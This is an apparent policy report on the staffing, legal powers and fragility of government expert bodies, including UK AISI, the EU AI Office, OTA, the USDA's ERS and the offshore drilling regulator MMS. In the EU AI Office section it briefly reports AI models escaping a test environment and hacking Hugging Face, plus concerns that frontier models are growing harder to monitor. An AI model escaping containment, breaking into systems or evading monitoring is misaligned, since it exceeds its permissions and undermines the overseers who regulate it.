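Before AISI took its present name in 2025, the government had promised to put it on a statutory footing, with the stated aim of strengthening its voluntary work with developers, according to *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, a summary from SCL, a society for technology lawyers. A statute could make AISI hard to abolish or redirect without giving it the power to demand models, so developers could still refuse its requests.

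Ministers later sounded less keen on giving AISI statutory powers. When asked about this in July 2025, Clark (2025) replied in *AI Security Institute* that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems at the point of use. Narayan (2026) gave a similar answer in *Artificial Intelligence* in April 2026 and described AISI's role as building evidence for government decisions. However, the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* found that many of those regulators lack technical AI expertise, resources and powers. By October, Narayan was promising to "legislate wherever necessary".

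There is a reasonable case for leaving AISI without legal powers to compel developers. It built a strong team and tested leading models without them, and the White House backed down within weeks. A law would also have to define what it regulates, and *AI safety*, a briefing for MPs (Rough, 2026), notes that experts still disagree about which risks are serious and how to reduce them. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee itself acknowledges that most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, beyond the reach of British law.

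Parliament could still make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain. But in September, such a law would have left OpenAI and Anthropic with conflicting demands from the British and American governments, and the American government has far more power over them. They might have released new models late in Britain, or not at all. A legal duty would have helped in one respect, by giving the companies a reason to tell the White House that they could not comply with its demands.

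The committee still wants legislation, and the ten gaps it identifies include not only access but also the lack of mandatory incident reporting and of a power to halt a model's deployment. Filling those two gaps would be useful even if pre-release access never failed again, because AISI can only report the dangers it finds. A statute could also set out AISI's duties to Parliament. In September the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to AISI's director that AISI had left a meeting request unconfirmed for almost two months, then proposed a date during a recess.

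Prime Minister Andy Burnham has so far relied on persuasion. AISI's directors wrote to him on 29 November (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*), and he read two passages to a parliamentary committee the next day. According to the transcript (Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*), the directors warned, with much uncertainty, that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". Neither passage deals with AISI's staffing, funding or legal position. Burnham responded by calling for an international agreement under which independent experts could check developers' work, perhaps from inside the companies. In the meantime, he asked the companies to be open and to work with AISI.

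If the directors are right about the pace of development, AISI's methods will also go out of date faster, and it will need to replace or retrain its specialists more often. A power to demand models would not help with that. Narayan made a related point about Britain's early factory laws, which achieved little until 1833 because the state had nobody capable of enforcing them. Parliament then created an inspectorate of four to cover thousands of mills. The most useful clauses of a statute for AISI might be ones that let it set its own pay and offer permanent posts to the people whose terms end in 2027.

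## The EU AI Office: legal powers and slow recruitment

The European Union has given its AI Office the legal powers that AISI and CAISI lack, but the office has struggled to hire people who can use them. It opened in June 2024 inside the European Commission, the EU's executive. One of its main jobs is to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models (those that can perform many different tasks), including frontier models.

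### What the office can demand

Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not enforce them. Since 2 August 2026 it can, through the AI Office. Between them, Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, and WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) list four powers:

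- The office can demand documents and information from a developer (Article 91 of the Act).
- It can evaluate a model and require the developer to give access to it (Article 92). The Act allows this when documents do not settle whether the developer complies, or when the office needs to investigate a risk of large-scale harm.
- It can require the developer to correct a fault or reduce a risk (Article 93).
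- It can fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fixed sum matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million.

Officials can also interview a company's staff during an investigation, and the EU can ban the company's products from its market, according to ABC News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026).

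The EU can now fine AI companies that refuse it access to their models, but earlier in 2026 it depended on their goodwill, much as AISI does. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that the EU was discussing access to a model with OpenAI and having more difficulty with Anthropic. The Commission had not yet decided which EU body would get access.

The Act still leaves a gap because it generally exempts testing done before a model's release. It was therefore unclear whether the Act applied when OpenAI models escaped a test environment in July and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The New York Times reported this in September, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Another weakness, according to Martino Lena, is that developers largely decide for themselves what "safe" means, which evaluation counts as conclusive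 and when to stop testing, and they need not disclose these as decisions. Officials who receive their documents therefore have to know enough to notice a poor choice presented as routine.

### From 36 people to more than 140

Published figures for the office's staff differ widely because they measure different things. data.europa.eu's *The European AI Office* lists six units in the office. Four deal with matters such as robotics, health and innovation policy. The other two, the regulation and compliance unit and the AI safety unit, handle most of the enforcement.

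In mid-2026 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told a member of the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff. Over 40 of them, most with technical backgrounds, worked in the safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on*. In late July, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gave a figure of 36 for the evaluation unit. This is probably the safety unit, counted on another date or without some types of staff. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* gave a combined figure of 71 for the safety and compliance units.

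ABC News reported that the office was adding 38 people who would begin monitoring companies. They are probably the contract staff whom the European Commission (2026) sought in a July call for applicants, which estimated about 40 openings in 2027. If so, few or none of them were at work when enforcement began.

| Figure | What it counts | Date |
|---|---|---|
| More than 140 | The whole office, all six units | Mid-2026 |
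| 71 | The compliance and safety units together | July 2026 |
| Over 40 | The safety unit | Mid-2026 |
| 36 | The evaluation unit, probably the safety unit | July 2026 |
| 38 or about 40 | New posts, mainly in the compliance and safety units | Probably during 2027 |

The office's staff has grown steadily, but more slowly than the Commission planned. In May 2024 the Commission announced an office of more than 140 people (Law Society of Ireland, *EU's AI office to employ more than 140*, 2024). Sixty were existing Commission staff, and the Commission hoped to fill the other 80 posts by the end of 2025 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Why work at the EU AI Office?*). In December 2024 the office had about 85 people, of whom about 30 worked specifically on the Act, according to Axel Voss, a German MEP who helped to negotiate it (*Getting serious about AI rules*, 2024). The total passed 100 in mid-2025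 and 125 that autumn. The Commission first reported more than 140 in mid-2026, about half a year after the target date.

The office had planned to be larger by then. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported in autumn 2025 that it planned to recruit another 35 people by the end of the year, which would have brought its staff to about 160. The published totals do not show whether it failed to hire them or lost other staff. In November 2025, MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* reported a plan for 53 more staff, partly because the Commission wanted to centralise enforcement that national authorities would otherwise have handled.

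### Why hiring takes so long

Pay is the most obvious obstacle. Transformer found that the office's 2025 job postings offered between $55,000 and $120,000, on which EU staff pay little tax. Michael McNamara, an Irish MEP, told Transformer that these salaries would be good in almost any other sector but cannot compete for AI experts. Technical staff at the top AI companies can easily earn more than a million dollars a year. András Baneth, a specialist in EU staffing, blamed rigid pay scales. The July 2026 call, for example, puts technology specialists in the same staff grade as lawyers and operations staff. AISI, by contrast, pays its technical staff a separate allowance.

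Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risks, says the procedure also takes several months and that applicants accept other jobs while they wait. The 2026 call invited people to express interest in jobs that would open over the following year, and an engineer who already has an offer from a company is unlikely to wait that long.

Commission staff must be EU citizens, which rules out American, British, Canadian, Indian and Chinese researchers. AISI, by contrast, can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical posts.

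Pressure for balance among the 27 member states narrows the choice further. Baneth doubted that any fixed rule required this and described it as an unspoken political wish, but a July 2026 vacancy notice for a legal officer refers to a list of underrepresented member states (European Commission, 2026). The list shows that recruiters pay some attention to nationality, but not how often it decides who gets a job.

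The remaining pool is small, and many of the people in it do not want to live in Brussels. Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank Interface, told Transformer that sought-after European experts often move to the United States for higher pay or choose cities such as London, Paris or Amsterdam. Any one of these obstacles might be manageable, but together they require the office to find a European citizen who understands frontier models, accepts a fraction of the industry salary, will move to Brussels and can wait months for an answer. The Commission could shorten its hiring procedure fairly easily, but the pay scales and the citizenship rule apply well beyond the AI Office.

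The office has still hired some strong people. It recruited 27 technology specialists in two rounds in 2024. The first member of the safety unit, Jan Brauner, came from the University of Oxford and the research organisation RAND, and others came from Google and AISI. But at least two of the office's staff left for AISI in 2025. Transformer found them through public LinkedIn posts, so the true number may be higher. Two departures are few in an office of more than 125, but they show that the office competes for staff with another public body as well as with industry. AISI also started with more than twice as much money as the AI Office, which had €46.5 million.

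### Senior posts left empty

The office opened without a head of its safety unit or a lead scientific adviser. In December 2025, after about 18 months, it appointed Matthieu Delescluse, who had two decades of experience in digital policy, to head the safety unit (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*).

Finding the lead scientific adviser took longer. The Commission looked among its own staff, according to MLex's *European Commission turns inward searching for AI lead scientific adviser*. Petropoulos and Reddel, in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, thought it very unlikely that an EU institution already employed a suitable AI scientist, and warned that an office without a well-qualified adviser would struggle to attract other technical staff. The Commission advertised the post in late 2024 and received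 dozens of applications, but the post was still vacant in May 2025 (Kroet, 2025, *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI*). By the end of July 2026, some 19 months after applications closed, the Commission had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor who works on proving that complex systems behave as intended (University of Oxford, *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*).

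Both posts are now filled, but they were vacant while the office was setting up its technical work, and still vacant when the rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. In March of that year, *Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk et al., 2025) noted that the office had not carried out any technical evaluations, while AISI had evaluated 16 models. The comparison is a little unfair, since the office was also organising a process with more than 1,000 participants to draft a code of practice for developers, a job AISI did not have. Still, the lack of evaluations left the European evaluators with less practice when they gained their legal powers.

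### Borrowed expertise

The office can make up for some of this with outside help. In June 2026 the Commission appointed a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts for two-year terms. The members have experience in fields such as frontier AI and technical auditing, and they advise on evaluation methods, large-scale risks and which models the strictest rules should cover, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The panel gives the office access to people who would never take a Commission job, but they are advisers and held only two regular meetings in their first six months. The second, on 23 November, was the first in person, according to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

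The Act also lets the Commission appoint independent experts, including panel members, to evaluate a model on its behalf. Such appointments avoid the pay scales and could bring in a specialist for a few weeks, for example to test whether a model helps with biological weapons. The office would still need its own staff to decide what to test and judge the results. Aviation regulators have found that relying on outside testers also carries risks.

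Other EU bodies also help. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, supports the Commission department that houses the AI Office, and Anthropic offered ENISA access to Mythos, Pisonero Hernández reported. The Commission's European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency takes part in the board that coordinates national authorities, according to the Commission. These bodies can supply skills in cybersecurity or online platforms, but none exists mainly to test frontier models.

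National authorities are a weaker source of support. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had notified the Commission of their single contact point for enforcement, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

### How many people would be enough?

In December 2024, Voss called for more than 200 people in the compliance and safety units by the end of 2025, noting that Virkkunen had promised 200 for the team enforcing the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. In 2026, eight think tanks and dozens of experts asked for 160 by 2030 in an open letter, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a Czech article. The article compares the 160 with a team of 36, so the figure probably refers to the evaluators. For the whole office, 160 would be an increase of only about 20 people.

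The Commission has responded with the roughly 40 contract posts for 2027. If it fills them all and nobody leaves, the compliance and safety units will have about 111 people, just over half of what Voss wanted two years earlier. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) says that enforcement also depends on member states giving their own authorities enough resources. Martino Lena writes that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the developers' laboratories. That would improve access but require more specialists.

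### The first four months of enforcement

The office started quickly, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Developers of models that might cause large-scale harm received extra questions. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, writes that the office "has done its homework".

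The office was also following up the summer's hacking incidents. Officials said OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about them before the public knew (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). Brando Benifei, who had led the Parliament's work on the Act, said instead that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post. In November the Commission asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

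All these steps rely on what the companies say. In a November open letter, The Future Society and other groups urged EU leaders to follow the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. They also asked the EU to build the capacity to check developers' claims, such as those about how much computing power they use and what their tests find.

A staff shortage may explain why the office has not visibly gone further, but there are other plausible reasons. Four months is a short time, and the Act treats requesting documents as the usual first step. The New York Times said limited staff and budgets had hampered enforcement, but it also reported that fears about Europe's competitiveness had slowed the law down. EU fines on American technology companies have already angered Trump, so the Commission might have been cautious even with 200 evaluators.

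The companies' replies will show more directly whether the office has enough staff. It has 71 people in the compliance and safety units, about two for each company that received a request. On top of their other work, these staff have to read the replies and decide which ones to check by testing the company's model.

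## Bodies abolished or moved by political decision: the Office of Technology Assessment and the US farm economists

The American, British and European AI bodies have all had trouble hiring or keeping staff, but their governments have kept them open. Two older American cases show how a closure or a forced move affects an expert body. In 1995 Congress stopped funding its Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), and in 2019 the Agriculture Department moved most of its Economic Research Service (ERS) from Washington to Kansas City.

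### Why Congress wanted its own experts

In the 1960s members of Congress complained that they depended on the president's agencies for technical advice. Senator Edward Bartlett pointed out in 1963 that committees often took expert advice from the very scientists who had conceived a programme and would spend the money if Congress approved it. Congress created OTA in 1972 to give it early, independent warning of the likely benefits and harms of new technologies. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* describes rules that made it hard for one party or chamber to control the office:

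- A board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party, set OTA's policies and appointed its director for up to six years. The chair alternated between the two chambers.
- Committee chairs could request studies, including on behalf of the senior member from the minority party. The board could also request them, and the director could start one after consulting the board.
- An advisory council reviewed OTA's work when the board asked. It had ten outside members, plus the heads of the Congressional Research Service and of Congress's auditor, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO).
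- Outside panels and contractors helped OTA's staff to define each study and carry it out.

OTA's reports set out options without recommending any. OTA could require information from executive agencies, but the law barred it from running laboratories, so it relied on evidence from others to assess technologies. In just over two decades it produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents.

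Serving so many committees was difficult for OTA. Its second director, Russell Peterson, drew up the office's own list of priorities, from space to inflation, but according to the encyclopedia article *Office of Technology Assessment*, this neglected its other purpose, serving the committees. The political scientist Bruce Bimber argues in *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996) that OTA became neutral largely because it had to satisfy committees and parties that disagreed with one another. An adviser that answered to only one of them would have had more reason to take sides.

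### The arguments over closing it

OTA's budget reached $21.3 million in fiscal 1995, and the law limited it to 143 employees. Budget documents listed 197 staff the year before, probably because the count included contractors. Republicans had just won both houses of Congress and wanted to shrink the government, including Congress's support staff. They gave OTA $3.6 million to shut down, and its funding ended in February 1996.

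OTA's opponents mainly argued that it duplicated the work of other agencies. The Senate Republican Policy Committee thought the Congressional Research Service could probably take over many of OTA's duties, according to *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*, an essay written during the dispute. Representative Ron Packard, who managed the bill in the House, said GAO could do the work too, though he conceded that OTA had "good, solid professionals" and had done a good job. Senator Daniel Inouye replied that GAO employed auditors, not scientists, that the research service was busy answering members' questions, and that both were likely to face cuts or extra work.

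Critics also called OTA slow, and they had better evidence for this criticism. A full study could take 18 months or more, and some appeared after Congress had decided the issue. Supporters answered that OTA also gave briefings, testimony and short papers while its studies were under way. Complaints about cost went back to 1979, when senators heard that many contracts had run over budget. OTA said this was mainly because it had changed the contractors' tasks as studies developed.

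The charge of bias was the hardest to settle. In 1980 the journalist Donald Lambro accused OTA of echoing Senator Ted Kennedy's views. In 1984 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, said that an OTA study of President Reagan's planned missile shield was aimed more at discrediting the project than at balanced analysis, but praised OTA's quality controls in the same paper. Three reviewers chosen by OTA's director backed the study, although Heritage described them as unsympathetic to missile defence. Representative Rush Holt, a physicist, said decades later that OTA had simply seen that the technology would not work as claimed. Even if OTA was right about the shield, it could still lose the trust of the party that wanted the project, and Democrats had dominated Congress for most of OTA's life.

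The bipartisan board was meant to protect OTA from this kind of distrust, but the House never formally appointed its members in the new Congress, so only the senators served. The 1972 act didn't protect OTA either, because Congress stopped funding the office without repealing the act. OTA still had its legal duties but nobody to carry them out. CAISI would have the same weakness under the House bill to write it into law.

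### Twenty-four years without a replacement

Representative Amo Houghton proposed moving most of OTA's analysts and money to the Congressional Research Service. The plan would have cut 50 of 190 jobs and about a third of the budget, but kept the core of the team together. The Senate Appropriations Committee objected that the two bodies worked so differently that a merger would substantially harm the research service, and the transfer never happened. Congress gave the team no other place to work together, although OTA's opponents had said that its professionals could work elsewhere in government.

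Congress then requested more studies from the National Academies, which advise the government on science, but its requests soon fell back to their earlier level. In 2001 it gave GAO up to $500,000 for a trial assessment, which covered the use of biometrics at the border. GAO published only 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019, fewer than one a year. OTA's 750 documents include many short papers, so the totals are not directly comparable, but GAO clearly worked on a much smaller scale.

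In January 2019, at Congress's urging, GAO announced a Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team. It started with 49 people and planned to grow to between 100 and 140, about the size of OTA's permanent staff. However, the team also audits federal science programmes, writes guides to estimating the cost of large projects and runs a laboratory for new auditing methods. GAO's role in technology assessment rested on instructions in committee reports rather than a statute. When the team was announced, OTA had been closed for 23 years, so most of its analysts would have retired or built careers elsewhere.

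Even a full replacement for OTA would advise a Congress less able to use its work. In a study commissioned by Congress, the National Academy of Public Administration found that committee staff had fallen by 38% between 1981 and 2015. It recommended strengthening GAO and the research service, and creating a small office to help committees recruit science advisers. It did not assess whether to revive OTA. One panel member, Michael McCord, explained that Congress had chosen not to revive OTA for 25 years and might not sustain a new office. In 2019 the House voted $6 million for OTA, but the final budget did not include the money.

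### Moving the farm economists

The Economic Research Service (ERS) studies farm markets, food and rural life. In August 2018 the agriculture secretary announced that ERS and the National Institute of Food and Agriculture, which awards research grants, would leave Washington. The secretary said the move would improve recruitment, bring the agencies closer to the people they served and save money. Staff learned in June 2019 that the agencies were going to Kansas City, and had about four months to decide whether to move or leave their jobs. GAO's *Evidence-Based Policy Making* (2022) found that the department's economic case left out the possible costs of losing staff and disrupting the agencies' work.

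A second review, GAO's *Agency Relocations* (2022), estimated that 121 of ERS's permanent full-time staff left in fiscal 2019, or 44% of the 273 people it had at the start of the year. The year before, 34 had left.

| End of fiscal year | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All permanent full-time staff | 273 | 210 | 193 | 246 |
| Economists | 165 | 131 | 129 | 168 |
| Staff with more than two years at ERS | 229 | 177 | 88 | 83 |

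ERS staffing reached its lowest point in July 2020, at about 150 people, which the year-end figures don't show. By the end of that fiscal year, the agency had also lost more than a third of its managers. Officials said this slowed the recovery because too few managers remained to make hiring decisions.

ERS published fewer research reports and journal articles in 2019 and 2020. The number of journal articles fell by more than half, according to *Moving USDA research units from D.C. to K.C. made them less productive* (2023), a news summary of the review. ERS kept publishing short-term forecasts for farm markets at the usual rate, because the law requires them and the agency gave them priority. Anyone who looked only at these required publications would therefore have missed the damage.

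Research output had largely recovered by the end of fiscal 2021, when ERS had slightly more economists than before the move. By June 2022 its total staff had also passed the 2018 level. But the number of staff with more than two years at ERS fell from 229 (84% of the total) before the move to 83 (34%) afterwards, and it was still dropping in 2021 while the total rose. It is unclear how much this loss of experience affected the quality of research, because GAO counted reports without assessing them and the newcomers may have been excellent economists.

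A few departures can badly disrupt an agency's work. The grants agency lost seven of its eight budget staff in a year, and its regular payments to universities went out about two months late.

ERS recovered much faster than Congress's capacity for technology advice because it kept its budget, its duties and some people who could train recruits. From November 2021, the department also relaxed the terms of the move by letting some recruits negotiate where they would work, which officials said helped with hiring. The department has done less to prepare for another loss of staff. GAO made eight recommendations, including plans for training and succession, and still listed all of them as open in March 2025.

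### Why officials bother to become experts

The experts in both cases had already learned their jobs. Gailmard and Patty (2007), in *Slackers and Zealots*, ask why officials would make the effort to gain expertise. Much of what an official learns, such as how an agency's records work or how a rule came about, has little value to other employers. Officials who spend years gaining such knowledge can lose the benefit if they lose the job or if their superiors stop listening to them.

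The model has two kinds of official. "Zealots" care about policy, while "slackers" care only about pay and conditions. The legislature cannot tell them apart. Events then unfold over two periods:

1. The legislature decides how much freedom to give the official over policy.
2. The official decides whether to become an expert, at a personal cost c. Experts can see the circumstances that will affect a policy's results, while other officials have to guess.
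3. The official chooses a policy within the limits set by the legislature.
4. The official either leaves for a better-paid job outside or tries to stay. An official who tries to stay succeeds with probability p, which measures job security.
5. If the official stays, the legislature sets a new limit on their freedom, knowing whether they became an expert.

In simplified notation, a zealot becomes an expert only if

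G + p(B − L) > c

Here G is what the zealot gains from making better policy now, B is the value of shaping policy later instead of leaving it to a successor, and L is the pay the zealot gives up by staying. In the model, G alone is assumed to be smaller than c. Nobody invests if officials have no job security, because p is then zero, or if they have no freedom over policy, because G and B are then both zero.

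Suppose c is 10, G is 4, B is 15 and L is 3. The zealot then invests only if 4 + 12p is more than 10, which means that p, the chance of keeping the job, must be above one half. If a new leadership is expected to listen less and B falls to 8, even complete job security gives only 4 + 5 = 9, which is less than 10, so the zealot does not invest. Expertise can therefore decline without any dismissals, because officials expect to lose their jobs or their influence. A threat of closure can do some of the same damage as an actual closure.

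In the model, slackers never invest in expertise, because they gain nothing from better policy. The legislature therefore cannot have neutral experts. It can have either "clerkship", in which nobody becomes an expert and everyone soon leaves, or "politicized competence", in which the experts have strong views about policy. This makes the suspicion of OTA easier to understand, since people who spend their careers studying weapons or energy usually have opinions about them. But OTA's analysts could only advise, and the model leaves out professional pride, which may lead people to master a subject even if they do not care which policy wins.

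The model also applies only to skills that are worth less outside the agency. An AI evaluator can sell much of what they know to a developer, so the fear of dismissal would not stop them learning how to test models. It could discourage them from learning the agency's classified methods or the history of its dealings with each company. CAISI's testers also have less reason to learn how to make their findings useful to government if the White House sets those findings aside. In a related model, Cameron, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016) find that agencies need quite different rules on pay and promotion depending on whether their experts could sell their skills to industry.

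### What happens when the president changes

A new president can reduce senior officials' influence without changing their job security, so changes of president allow a partial test of the model. *Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the U.S. Federal Government* (Bolton, de Figueiredo and Lewis, 2016) follows the careers of 3.5 million federal employees from 1988 to 2011, excluding political appointees and employees of the military departments. It separately examines the Senior Executive Service, the roughly 7,000 career managers who work most closely with political appointees.

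About 7.7% of these senior managers left in an ordinary year and 9.3% in a president's first year, a difference of about 110 departures. The effect was larger where an agency's mission clashed with the president's ideology, as when a liberal agency had a Republican president. The study estimates that, over three years including a change of president, 25.9% of senior managers would leave an agency that had such a clash and was also a low priority for the president, compared with 19.8% at an agency with neither problem and no change of president.

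The pattern fits the idea that experts stay in government when they have influence. Departures were lower in agencies whose work the president mentioned in the State of the Union address, and the effect of an ideological clash faded after the third year. Specialists and managers just below the senior service were slightly less likely to leave in a president's first year, perhaps because their superiors' departures opened up promotions. Such promotions would reduce the loss of experience, since the people moving up already know the agency.

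In *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, Spenkuch, Teso and Xu found no political cycles in the civil service as a whole between 1997 and 2019. This is compatible with political cycles among senior managers, because a few thousand people barely affect an average taken over the entire workforce. But these managers are often the people who remember why an agency made its earlier decisions.

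Neither study measures whether officials stopped learning, which is the model's more original claim. The data also don't cover the Trump administration's mass dismissals of 2025 or the recent political pressure on the US nuclear regulator. *Implementing Schedule F*, a research summary, examines a proposal to let presidents dismiss many mid-level and senior career officials at will, which would lower p in the model. It reports that merit-based civil services tend to perform better and have less corruption.

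The Steamboat Inspection Service was an exception. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Personnel Is Policy*, the service had an expert at its head even when politicians were filling the Post Office with thousands of loyalists, because they took it for granted that the service needed one. Insecure jobs may therefore do less harm where politicians themselves want technical competence, although one agency is not much evidence.

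### The closure of 18F

On 1 March 2025 the Trump administration closed 18F, a team of about 90 software engineers, designers and other specialists who helped federal agencies build and buy digital services. The General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's property and purchasing, had set up the team in 2014, but its leaders now called 18F non-critical.

Most of 18F's staff had skills that private employers wanted, so job insecurity probably did little to stop them learning. The closure may still make such people less willing to take government jobs, especially at lower pay. It also broke up a group that had learned how particular agencies worked and which contractors' promises to doubt. Agencies can still use the code and guides that 18F published, but they can no longer ask the team to explain them.

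## Offshore drilling: a regulator outpaced by its industry

The Minerals Management Service (MMS) oversaw oil and gas drilling in US federal waters from 1982 to 2010. It lost capacity much more slowly than OTA, which Congress shut down with one budget decision. Oil companies moved into deeper water with new equipment, while the agency's workforce shrank and many of its inspectors lacked proper training. On 20 April 2010, the Macondo well blew out in the Gulf of Mexico as the rig Deepwater Horizon was finishing it for BP. The accident killed 11 people and released more than four million barrels of oil.

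### Nine times the wells, the same number of inspectors

The number of producing wells in Gulf waters more than 1,000 feet deep rose from 65 in 1985 to 602 in 2009, according to *Supplemental Information Regarding Federal Regulation of Deepwater Drilling* (2010), a memo by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. Deepwater oil production grew by 2,000% over the same period. MMS had 60 inspectors in the Gulf at the time of the accident, nearly the same number as in 1985. Two months before the accident, its parent, the Interior Department, had asked for money to hire six more.

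The department's own review, the Outer Continental Shelf Safety Oversight Board's *Report to Secretary of the Interior Ken Salazar* (2010), counted 55 inspectors for about 3,000 facilities in the Gulf, compared with five for 23 on the Pacific coast. It also quoted a 2007 consultants' report, which found that staffing had fallen by 36% since 1983, while offshore oil production had risen by 185% since 1982. By those figures, each employee was responsible for about four and a half times as much oil as before. This ratio exaggerates the growth in work, because one deepwater platform can produce as much as many shallow ones, but the newer facilities were also larger, more complex and farther from shore.

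The agency's budget did not keep up either. In its *FY 1997 Budget Justification*, the Minerals Management Service requested $189.4 million, its smallest request since 1990, even though it had taken on extra duties. In a separate paper on deepwater drilling, the agency noted that activity had accelerated rapidly and would mean more work for technical and administrative staff. The low request may not reflect what managers thought the agency needed, since an agency's request has to fit the president's budget.

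Engineers who reviewed permits were under similar pressure. In the New Orleans district, applications to modify permits rose 71% in four years to 2,136 in 2009, more than eight every working day. The engineer on call there took 15 to 20 calls a week outside office hours but could not open the permit database from home. Engineers told the Board's investigators that some companies called one district office after another until someone gave approval.

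### Inspectors who learned from the companies

An ordinary MMS inspector could rise only to grade 11 of the 15 grades on the main federal pay scale. Each Gulf district office had one lead inspector at grade 12 and one supervisor at grade 13, and inspectors had no route to promotion beyond the district. They worked on offshore rigs but received no hazard pay. Graham and Reilly (2011) observed in *Testimony of Senator Bob Graham and the Honorable William Reilly* that few people have the expertise needed in technically complex industries, and that government cannot match what private companies pay them.

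MMS had no formal training or certification for inspectors, so new recruits learned from experienced colleagues for a period that varied by office. The Bureau of Land Management, which inspects onshore oil and gas wells for the same department, had a certification programme that took more than a year and ended in an exam. Almost half of the MMS inspectors who answered the Board's survey said they had not had enough training. Some relied on company representatives to explain the equipment they were inspecting.

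The agency preferred recruits with oil industry experience because it could not train beginners properly. These recruits brought practical knowledge, but hiring from the industry also meant that many inspectors had friends and relatives at the companies. One inspector arrived at a facility and found that the operator had flown in the inspector's brother, who worked for the company elsewhere, to act as compliance officer. The inspector refused to work with his brother present, and the company supplied someone else. In 2009 inspectors made 41% of their visits alone, which made them more dependent on company staff and left them without a colleague to back them up in an argument.

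### Standards that the industry wrote

MMS took many of its technical rules from the industry. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *BP and Other Companies Exploited a Regulatory Agency*, a critical account by an advocacy group, cites a Washington Post finding that the agency had adopted at least 78 industry-written standards. Regulators in other technical fields also use such standards, because companies often know the most about new equipment. But a regulator needs enough expertise to notice when a standard is too weak or incomplete.

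The rules for cementing wells show how MMS deferred to the companies. Cement holds the steel lining of a well in place and keeps oil and gas from escaping around it. In 2000 MMS questioned whether it should keep letting companies choose their cementing methods, because many wells had developed pressure problems. A committee representing 70 operating companies said it would oppose detailed requirements. In 2003 the agency left such requirements out of its final rule and said it would consider acting once the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, finished its guidelines. At Macondo, BP skipped a test of the cement's quality and used only six centralizers, the devices that keep the lining in the middle of the hole. The House committee's staff concluded that these decisions might have made a blowout more likely.

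### The blowout preventer nobody told the engineer to check

A blowout preventer is a stack of heavy valves on top of a well. One of its last defences is the blind shear ram, a pair of blades meant to cut through the drill pipe and seal the hole. MMS received several warnings that the blades might fail. A July 2001 report recommended two blind shear rams on every deepwater blowout preventer. In December 2002 a second report described a "grim picture" of the rams' chances of success in an emergency.

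The agency revised its drilling rules in February 2003 but did not require a second ram. Companies instead had to show in their permit applications that the ram could cut the pipe. In September 2004 a third report found that the people running at least some working rigs had not considered issues that determined whether their rams would cut the pipe.

After the accident, the New Orleans district's drilling engineer, Frank Patton, testified that nobody had ever told him to look for this information when he reviewed applications. MMS had expert reports in its files and had turned part of their advice into a rule, but Patton, who applied the rule, did not know he should check for compliance. The Gulf offices also had no standard protocol for engineering reviews that could have prompted him to check.

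A proper check might not have prevented the disaster. Macondo's blowout preventer failed to close the well, but investigators were still working out why when the main inquiry reported in January 2011. Even a convincing calculation in an application could be wrong about how the ram would perform a mile underwater.

MMS also kept using a forecasting tool it knew was inadequate. In 2000 it told companies that existing models could not predict how oil would behave after a deepwater spill, and that it would require a better model. It never did, and the model in use in 2010 covered only surface spills.

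### How far the Commission blamed the regulator

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which President Barack Obama set up in May 2010, put most of the blame on the companies. *Deep Water* (2011), its report, traced the immediate causes of the blowout to mistakes by BP, the cementing contractor Halliburton and the rig's owner, Transocean. Graham and Reilly, its co-chairs, told Congress that most of these mistakes came from poor management. They added that government rules did not address several key causes, and that regulators lacked the resources or expertise to address others.

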